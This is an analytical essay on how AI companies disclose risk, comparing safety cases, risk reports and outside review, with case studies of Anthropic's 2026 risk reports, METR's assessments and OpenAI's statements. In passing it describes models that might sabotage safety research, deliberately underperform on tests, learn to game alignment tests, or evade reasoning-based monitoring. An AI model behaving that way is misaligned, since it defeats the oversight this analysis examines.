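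OpenAI has come closest to Barnett's model in an essay by its chief scientist, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki is concerned that nobody is prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising this fast. He says OpenAI is pursuing recursive self-improvement anyway because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier of research. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks greatly speeding up AI research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. He argues that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI built by others.

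Pachocki is vaguer about stopping. He writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed", the same phrase that made Clune's promise so hard to check. OpenAI mainly checks whether its alignment methods work by reading the reasoning that its models write out as they solve problems, and he reports that this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI could use that decline as a stopping condition, but he doesn't say how unreliable the method would have to get before the company stopped training more capable models.

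### The correction to OpenAI's blog

OpenAI launched a blog for informal alignment research in December 2025. Its first post described the research as being about how to "develop and deploy" more and more powerful AI, especially systems that could recursively improve themselves. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog* (2025). He appreciated the directness but had assumed that a safety team's job included finding out whether anyone could build such a system safely, and arguing against building it if not. The post seemed to treat that question as settled.

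An OpenAI researcher thanked him and agreed that if the company couldn't do this safely, "we should not do it at all". The authors then corrected the post, *Hello World*. It now says they research how to "safely" develop and deploy such AI, and a footnote quotes a paragraph from OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). In that paragraph, the company treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and says that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. It adds that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

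The correction made the post more accurate about OpenAI's stated views but didn't change the aim of the research. The post still presents that aim as working out how to build self-improving AI, without asking whether to build it. The rule in the footnote covers deploying superintelligent systems, not developing them, and a self-improving system could become dangerous inside the company before anyone deployed it. The strongest commitment, not to do it at all if it can't be safe, appears in the reply to Habryka but not in the post.

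A safety researcher at OpenAI later explained that it is easier to study whether one particular path to self-improving AI looks safe so far than whether any path could be safe. The researcher planned to look for safety problems along the way and try to fix them. If the fixes didn't seem to be working, the team would gather the evidence and present the most compelling case it could. The researcher admitted that this was riskier than settling the question in advance, but thought it more practical.

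That reasoning explains why a safety team would work on something so dangerous. People can still disagree with it, and they might ask who would hear the team's case and what would happen next. The public got the explanation because the authors had published a clumsy sentence and somebody complained.

### A case from two political directions

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo had disagreed about the bill. Ball was then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, and Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI. The next month, in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they argued together that companies should disclose much more, either voluntarily or by law.

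Ball and Kokotajlo started from a claim that AI companies had made themselves, that society should set AI policy democratically. People can't do that if they don't know what the companies are building. A badly informed public, they thought, might pass laws that did more harm than good, or might do nothing when it needed to act. This gives both people who fear overregulation and people who fear AI a reason to want companies to publish. They also warned that a company could build a world-changing system known only to its own staff and a few senior officials, which they considered incompatible with republican government.

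They proposed four measures:

- When a company first sees a major new capability in one of its models, it would tell the public, without explaining how it got there. It could do this anonymously through a government institute.
- Companies would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
- Companies would publish their safety cases, with redactions if necessary, so that scientists and the public could evaluate them.
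- The law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

Only the third measure would require a company to publish its reasoning about danger. The others would give people facts to check that reasoning against, and protect employees who knew the reasoning was false. Together they are better than a requirement to publish reasoning alone, because published reasoning is much more useful to readers who have another way to find out what the company is doing.

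But Ball and Kokotajlo didn't want regulators to have to approve the safety cases. This probably made the proposal easier for Ball to support. It also means a company could publish a bad safety case, read many good objections to it, and go ahead anyway.

### A reason to publish is not a reason to build

None of the five arguments can show that a project is justified. A company could describe the dangers of its work candidly, welcome every criticism, and still be doing something it shouldn't.

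Readers disagreed along these lines about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, and warned that if AI systems learned to build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them. It also said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, in a passage quoted by Scientific American.

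In a LessWrong discussion of the statement, one reader was heartened that a company would more or less ask to be stopped, as long as everyone else was stopped too. Another thought Anthropic was admitting that it didn't know how to solve alignment, yet racing ahead anyway because it feared less cautious companies would win. The second reader argued that a company that does this is itself one of the bad actors.

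A later comment set out what Anthropic would have to believe to justify its work. Anthropic should stop if catastrophe is almost certain whoever builds the technology, and may as well go ahead if there is no danger. In between, its work reduces the risk only if it is safer than its competitors by enough to make up for speeding everyone up. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds the technology first and 12% if Anthropic does. If Anthropic's involvement speeds up the race and so adds ten percentage points to the risk, the total is 22% even if Anthropic is sure to win, and the world would have been safer without it.

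Anthropic's statement helped these readers work out what they disagreed about, but to settle it they would need to know how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how much it speeds those rivals up. One reader wanted a stronger commitment and suggested that Anthropic let anyone who gave it $100 billion within a week sue the company if it broke or changed its safety policy in the next five years.

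## The view that builders should publish evidence of risk, not an argument for safety

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to publish their safety cases. Some other supporters of openness think that is the wrong document to ask for, because its writers have to reach a conclusion their employer already wants. They would rather companies published what they know about the risks, including whatever looks bad, and let readers judge.

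### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose again that a company has built a model that finds flaws in software. It might claim that the model won't enable an amateur to break into a hospital's computers. As evidence, it might report that 30 amateurs spent a week using the model to attack a copy of a hospital's network, and none got in. The argument would then have to show that this test resembles the real danger. The copy would need to be about as easy to attack as a real hospital's network, the volunteers would need to try as hard as a criminal, and the model would need to perform at its full ability.

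Laying out the reasoning like this shows critics where to look for mistakes. One critic might point out that a criminal has months, not a week. Another might calculate that if one amateur in twenty could succeed, a test with 30 people would still produce no successes about a fifth of the time. The company might respond by adding filters that block requests to attack hospitals, and would then need evidence that the filters work. A full safety case combines many smaller arguments of this kind.

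The method comes from older industries. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must write safety cases. The offshore rule followed the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which explosions and fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have been adapting the method to AI since 2024.

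Advocates of safety cases want the developer to carry the burden of proof because it knows the most about its system and stands to profit from it. A regulator who had to prove danger would need to find the flaw first. Advocates also like that a safety case lets the developer choose its own tests and safeguards, as long as it can defend them, because nobody yet knows which ones a good AI law should require.

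Anthropic recommends something similar for the whole industry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. For example, once AI systems could plausibly sabotage the work of people who rely on them, the developer should make a strong argument that the systems won't do so in a way that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which of these arguments are good enough. But it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors don't.

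### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, who set out the case for risk reports in a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof. But he worries that a company's researchers will tend to look for reasons to think a model is safe if their job is to argue that it is. In the hospital example, they might report the test with amateurs and never run one with skilled hackers.

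Greenblatt thinks two features of AI companies make this worse. First, a company would very likely go ahead even if its researchers couldn't make a good case for safety (in 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause). Second, the company would want the document to make it look as good as possible. Researchers who wrote honestly could therefore embarrass their employer without stopping the project.

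He also doesn't expect companies to write safety cases that would hold up against the risks he worries about most, so readers will have to rely on the underlying evidence anyway. He thinks people disagree too much about the dangers of powerful AI for one company's verdict to settle much, and that existing safety policies are so weak and vague that a company could follow its own and still take serious risks.

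A risk report would instead give the strongest arguments on both sides. Greenblatt admits that the people writing it might still feel pressure to play down bad news. A commenter on the essay doubted that switching to risk reports would matter much, because researchers who would leave an extreme danger out of a safety case would probably leave it out of a risk report too.

The commenter is right that a new title won't make anyone braver. Changing what the authors have to deliver might help more, since a risk report doesn't fail just because it admits a gap. But Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, gives reason not to expect too much. The company used a staff survey to help argue that the risk from automated R&D, meaning AI doing the research that improves AI, was low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that it didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR criticised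 the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

METR could publish these criticisms because Anthropic had asked for an outside review. Outside review is the other half of Greenblatt's proposal. He wants groups with no financial ties to the company to check the evidence, ask for more when they need it, and comment publicly on the level of risk. They would also say whether the company's cuts to the public version followed its redaction policy and whether they hid important evidence.

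Ideally, outsiders would write the report, working inside the company with the same access as an employee. Greenblatt warns that staff might put less in writing if they knew that someone in the building could publish it. He suggests that companies start with pilots in which they keep full control over the information, so that everyone has practised before the reports become essential.

### When missing evidence looks like permission

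Greenblatt raises a serious counterargument to his own view, which is that an AI company can hide evidence that looks bad or avoid looking for it. Suppose a company never checks whether its model would sabotage safety research. If the company has to make a safety case, the missing test weakens that case, and the natural conclusion is that the company can't show the model is safe and should wait. If it only has to report the evidence, readers may see "no compelling evidence for risks" and conclude that the company can go ahead.

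He replies that companies required to write safety cases will mostly write bad ones. Critics will then point this out, but he doesn't expect that to persuade anyone to act. Strong evidence of danger would be more likely to, and he thinks employees are less likely to look for it if their company concentrates on arguing for safety. He still wants companies to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly that their systems are very safe. They could also include a safety case in the risk report, along with criticism of it.

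Which side is right depends a lot on whether anyone can block a project over a bad safety case. If a regulator can keep an oil platform closed, a bad safety case has consequences even if the public never hears about it. Nobody has that power over most AI development, so a safety case can only have an effect by persuading people, and Greenblatt's prediction that a bad one would change little is plausible. Someone could consistently support risk reports now and mandatory safety cases once a regulator has the power to reject them.

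Relying on a company's failure to show safety also has a practical problem. Outsiders can't easily rule out that a company has a much stronger model it hasn't mentioned, or that a model is deliberately doing badly on tests. Greenblatt therefore isn't sure that any AI company could prove its safety to outsiders today without giving them much more information and access. If every company fails to prove its safety, the public can't use that failure to tell which ones are more dangerous.

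### Why not publish with each new model

Greenblatt opposes requiring companies to publish their other safety documentation when they release a model, although the timing would be convenient because they already publish a system card then. Companies are often in a rush to release, and the process is already complicated. If a document can delay a launch, the people writing it will face enormous pressure to finish on time, even if the result is poor. The rush could also take safety researchers away from more useful work.

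He also thinks most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. A company might train a model in January, use it for months to write code and run experiments, and release it in June. A thief could steal the model in February, and if the model is misaligned, it could start sabotaging research as soon as staff rely on it. A report published in June would come too late for either. Tying reports to releases could also encourage people to think a model is harmless until customers can use it.

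Models that a company never releases are an even bigger problem. If progress became very fast or companies became more secretive, they might keep their most capable models internal for a long time, and a rule that applies only at release wouldn't cover those models. One commenter added that requiring a risk assessment before release could make this more likely, because it would give companies another reason not to release.

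Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports. They would also have to cover any unreleased model that was significantly more capable than anything the public could use, once the company had been using it for long enough. He would accept a delay of a few months so that companies didn't have to reveal their next product.

Under a regular schedule, a company may start using a dangerous model the day after it publishes a report, leaving readers to judge that model by evidence about older ones until the next report. Greenblatt thinks this is acceptable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards are strong enough for the models it might train in the next several months. If AI began to speed up its own development, reports would have to come more often.

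### Cotra's case for public evidence

By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. People in the industry were discussing how outside groups could audit companies' safety cases or verify their promises to slow down. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that this was premature. Cotra works at METR, one of the groups that would do the verifying, but she wrote in a personal capacity.

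Cotra complains that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor can't do much with a statement that a company monitors its AI agents carefully. If the company instead wrote that its monitor had caught 45 of 50 attempts at sabotage planted by staff, outsiders could ask how realistic the attempts were and what happened in the other five. Even precise results can mislead. When companies publish scores on alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

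She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and devising tests for them. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult questions. Cotra expects three benefits.

Companies could learn from one another. Researchers at AI companies already read rivals' system cards and risk reports to see how they handle problems such as monitoring, but these documents rarely have enough detail for anyone to copy a method and test it. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share the details privately.

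Scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards, but at the moment they know too little to do so effectively. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, and they have much less to gain than company employees from moving quickly, so Cotra expects them to balance safety and speed differently.

Requiring evaluators to publish their evidence and methods would also let readers judge the evaluators and make weak work harder to hide. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether it investigated thoroughly, and a company could hire whichever evaluator was most lenient.

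Cotra accepts that no investigation can publish everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Most people will never read a technical report that carefully, so they would rely on independent experts who had, but they could at least choose which experts to rely on.

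### How Anthropic's risk reports work

Anthropic's 2026 policy resembles Greenblatt's proposal in several ways. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report describes the company's position on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every model available to the public on that date, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated R&D than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic concludes between reports that it is using such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

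Each report describes the main ways a catastrophe could happen, the evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. Anthropic has promised to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. It must also disclose noteworthy cases where it departed from the safeguards in its previous report, so readers can compare what it did with what it had described.

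If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high, and it justifies going ahead partly because others would do so anyway, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. When this reasoning is a major part of the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough. This is far from Greenblatt's ideal of a report by outsiders, because Anthropic's own experts write the report and its executives approve it.

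Anthropic discloses each cut in the public version and aims to give a brief reason. It must commission a full external review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated R&D and the cuts would stop a reader of the public version from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company's leaders or the trust can decide that the cuts are that serious, and employees who see the full text can complain if they disagree. According to a version history from Anthropic (2026), the trust has also been able to request a review since April.

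Reviewers conducting a full review can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They can publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, but not confidential information.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the situation as of 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. If developers reported only on models they release, the public might never have heard of Model 2.

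Anthropic's most embarrassing disclosure was about the filters meant to stop its models from helping someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, it failed to run them on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and revised its past assessment of the risk. A company arguing that its filters made its models safe would have had an obvious reason to leave this out.

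Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had doubted that risk reports like Anthropic's would be useful. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. His praise depended on the assumption that the company wasn't silently omitting the worst of it.

Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated R&D at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its models now did so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, but the company didn't yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

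The unpublished version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

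The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as one way to cross the threshold for automated R&D, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed of research isn't quite the same, since progress may not speed up in proportion. Anthropic's public sentence could be true and still leave readers thinking the company was further from a factor of two than it was. Publishing the estimate and its uncertainty would have prevented this, which supports Cotra's preference for evidence over summaries.

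### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic first tried this kind of outside review with a pilot report in 2025. It gave METR all the text it had cut from the public version and asked whether the cuts were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published that October, METR was pleased with the process but warned that its methods wouldn't be robust against a company that tried to game the review.

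A year later, METR had much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators could see that information and share their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

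In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful for the public to see, but it came twelve weeks after Anthropic's report, by which time the company had released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

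METR's other publication was its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff about fifteen times, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

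METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Greenblatt had suggested that full risk reports, with outside review, should begin once AI made algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR measured the models' abilities rather than their algorithms, but its estimate suggests that Anthropic is probably close to that point or past it.

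The terms of the study let Anthropic cut any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

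This falls well short of Cotra's standard, even though METR, her employer, did the work. Readers know METR's estimate, its uncertainty and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement for much of the reasoning. Some readers did trust it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the study had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

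Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, and it points to a conflict in Cotra's argument. She wants companies to learn from each other's safety practices, but a rival may also be able to use the best evidence about how AI speeds up research to speed up its own. The conflict should be smaller for evidence about monitoring or alignment, because copying those methods usually makes everyone safer.

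Redactions don't always matter this much. METR studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, none of the information the companies redacted was important to METR's conclusions.

### The dispute over British testing

The UK AI Security Institute is another source of evidence because it tests models from several companies before release, but it depends on those companies for access. In September 2026, Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*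 that some people in Britain feared only the US government would get to review the most advanced AI.

Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior American official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If so, a similar request might explain the decision about Mythos 5.1, and that decision would then be weak evidence of Anthropic's own attitude to scrutiny.

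In October, the American government reversed its position and again allowed developers to share models with the institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

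## The view that safety statements mainly signal responsibility

Sceptics doubt that anyone can learn much about a company from what it writes about its own safety. A careless company that wants to look careful might publish much the same statement as a careful company that wants people to understand the risks. Economists and biologists have studied this problem for decades as part of signalling theory, which helps show which statements deserve this doubt.

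### Cheap talk and costly signals

The basic model comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about employers who can't tell how good a job applicant is. Spence imagined two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. In his example, education doesn't make either kind more productive, but the better worker finds it easier, so a unit of education costs the weaker worker 1 and the better worker 0.5.

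Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education would cost a weaker worker 1.5, which is more than the extra 1 it would earn. It would cost a better worker only 0.75, so only the better worker gets it, and employers can tell the two apart. Employers would learn nothing if they asked for half a unit, because both kinds of worker would get it, or if they asked for 3 units, because neither would.

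Education is a costly signal here because the weaker worker finds it too hard to obtain. A 200-page safety report also takes a lot of work, but it is a poor signal because a careless company with plenty of staff can produce one about as easily as a careful company can. A promise to delay a product whenever a safety test fails is a better signal, because a company that expects to fail many tests would lose much more by keeping it. But the promise can also be too demanding for everyone, like the 3 units of education. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and even a very careful company might refuse to stop while its rivals carried on.

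Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send, so a careless sender can use it as easily as a careful one. It works well when both sides want the same thing. Two friends who want to meet can rely on a text message, because neither gains by sending the other to the wrong café. But Joel Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the theory, explains that cheap talk conveys no information when every sender wants the same response. If job applicants could get a higher wage just by claiming to be good workers, they would all make the claim. AI companies are in a similar position, because careful and careless ones both want the public to trust them.

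Sarita Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies the theory to AI developers and examines how easily someone could fake each signal. A gazelle's high leap in front of a predator is hard to fake because a slow gazelle can't do it. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can evolve the same colours, which makes the warning less reliable. Rosenstock considers declarations of ethical principles closer to the frogs' colours. Even when a declaration is sincere, readers may learn nothing from it about how the company will behave.

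Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, later resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Anyone who judged in 2022 that Leike was sincere was probably right, but that judgment didn't help them much in predicting what OpenAI would do.

### How much a reader can learn

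How well a safety statement signals responsibility depends on what it contains, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 200 AI developers, half of them careful and half careless. A general statement about taking safety seriously comes from 95 of the careful developers and 90 of the careless ones. But 80 of the careful developers and only 20 of the careless ones also make a promise that outsiders can check, such as withdrawing a model if investigators trace a real attack to it.

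| What the developer does | Careful developers | Careless developers | Chance that such a developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a general statement | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Publishes nothing | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Makes the checkable promise | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Doesn't make the promise | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Before reading anything, you would give any developer a 50% chance of being careful. The general statement raises this to 51%, so reading it tells you little. Silence lowers it to 33%, a much bigger change, but you would rarely learn from it because only 15 of the 200 developers are silent.

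A checkable promise is far more useful than a statement of values, though a developer may not make one. If a company published 20 pages about its values and one sentence containing such a promise, nearly all the usefulness would come from that sentence. A reader who only counts which companies have published something would not learn which of them made a checkable promise.

These percentages can also change once people start to rely on them. If investors began rewarding companies for making the promise, and 60 careless developers made it instead of 20, the chance that a developer who made it was careful would fall from 80% to 57%. Rosenstock expects this to happen to any signal that people reward, unless it is very hard to fake.

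### Ethics washing and safety-washing

Critics call it ethics washing when an organisation talks about ethics to improve its reputation without changing what it does. Safety-washing is the same practice applied to safety. Both terms come from greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it is doing for the environment.

A company can mislead readers without lying. Rosenstock gives the example of a company that advertises a good score on one test and leaves out bad scores on related ones, a practice so common that people tend to regard it as ordinary business. It works because readers usually assume that an explanation includes the important facts and gives each appropriate weight. They may assume this even more readily when a company publishes through academic channels, because they expect scientists to share what they know and may forget that these scientists have a product to sell.

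The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported impact statements but warned that they could be counterproductive if they became an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. Authors can also use a statement to answer an accusation in advance, as one music AI team did when it defended collecting songs from Spotify.

OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety and alignment drew several complaints of this kind. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance group at Oxford, told Nolan that the company seemed to be preparing justifications for future actions that might not meet its own past standards. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, saw the company's approach as part of a push to minimise government oversight. MIRI complained in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that OpenAI had overlooked difficulties with alignment that it had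 explicitly acknowledged before. MIRI's complaint is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the old documents with the new one. The other two depend partly on guesses about OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI may have changed its mind.

Critics are also suspicious of alarming statements. In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't believe that the statement was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought there was no chance of a coordinated slowdown. If he is right that there is no chance, Anthropic risks very little by asking for one, because it will never have to follow through. By September, both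 Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing part of their own training. Slowing training is better evidence of concern than calling for a slowdown, because the company gives something up.

Another worry is that builders who have written a safety statement will feel entitled to go ahead. Psychologists call a similar effect moral licensing, in which someone who has done a good deed feels freer to do a bad one. A team that has spent a week writing about misuse might feel that it has dealt with the problem and stop worrying about it. If so, writing a statement could be worse than not writing one. The opposite is also plausible, since people who have described a danger in public may be embarrassed to ignore it. Researchers could test which effect is stronger among AI developers by asking a random half of a group of teams to write a statement before deciding whether to release a risky model, then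 comparing the two halves' decisions.

It also matters whether these statements make the public more trusting, which would be good if the company deserved it. Rosenstock wants people's trust to match how trustworthy a developer is, so researchers should measure whether readers trust a company more after a checkable promise than after a vague one. If both reassured people equally, companies would have little reason to write the more demanding, checkable kind.

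### Michael Dickens's complaint

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, objects to what companies leave out of their plans for aligning superintelligent AI. Many of these plans rely on what he calls alignment bootstrapping, which means using AI slightly smarter than people to work out how to align much smarter AI. *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (2025) compares this to NASA planning a moon landing before the invention of metalworking, building its rockets from wood and reporting good progress because it has moved from maple to oak. Dickens thinks the companies are similarly using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty.

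He accepts that someone could defend such a plan by admitting that it might well kill everyone, but arguing that another company would otherwise build superintelligence using an even worse plan. He thinks this argument is wrong, but he can understand it. He complains that, as far as he knows, nobody has made it while working directly on building or aligning superintelligence. He wants AI companies to begin every major safety proposal by admitting that the plan is "frighteningly risky", and to push for global regulation so that they don't have to use it.

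Dickens argues that companies make the danger worse if they don't tell people how hard alignment is, because governments won't take the risk seriously and nobody will coordinate a slowdown. The more cautious companies will then conclude that they have no choice but to follow a dangerous plan.

The companies have admitted more than this might suggest. In another post, *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, Dickens grants that some of the plans acknowledge ways in which bootstrapping could fail. OpenAI's 2022 plan also did this. Since Dickens wrote, Jakub Pachocki's essay for OpenAI has called for "extreme caution". But a company can acknowledge such risks and still think its plan is safe enough, and Dickens wants the companies to admit that their plans aren't.

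Dickens assumes that the companies privately agree with him. A company that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% might think its plan was acceptable, and it would then be lying if it signed his disclaimer. Asking each company for its own estimate and its reasons would be more useful. Readers could then see whether a company was hiding its fears or was much more optimistic than Dickens.

If every company adopted the disclaimer, it could soon stop being evidence of responsibility. A careless company could copy the wording, and might even like the suggestion that its technology was powerful enough to end the world. Supporting strict regulation would be harder to fake, because the company would have to follow the rules if they took effect.

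### GPT-2

Researchers accused OpenAI of using a warning as an advertisement when it announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, but even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

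OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to give the field more time to discuss what to do about such systems.

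OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they not publish before a set time, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*. This led to a wave of stories on the same day. *Wired* called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", a much more confident claim than OpenAI had made.

OpenAI's announcement that it would withhold GPT-2 annoyed many researchers. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in a post reproduced by Zeus News that OpenAI might be sincerely worried but also had a history of using its blog to attract attention to immature work. He considered GPT-2 a normal step forward that dozens of other groups could have taken within a month or two, so he couldn't see what withholding it would achieve. The EFF, a digital rights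 group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without providing evidence for them.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, took the decision more seriously. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford that, but many of the people trying to defend against it could not. But the delay also gave everyone at least a couple of months to prepare. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

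OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, and let outside researchers study the larger versions before the public could use them. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, though none had released a full-sized copy. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also adopted staged releases.

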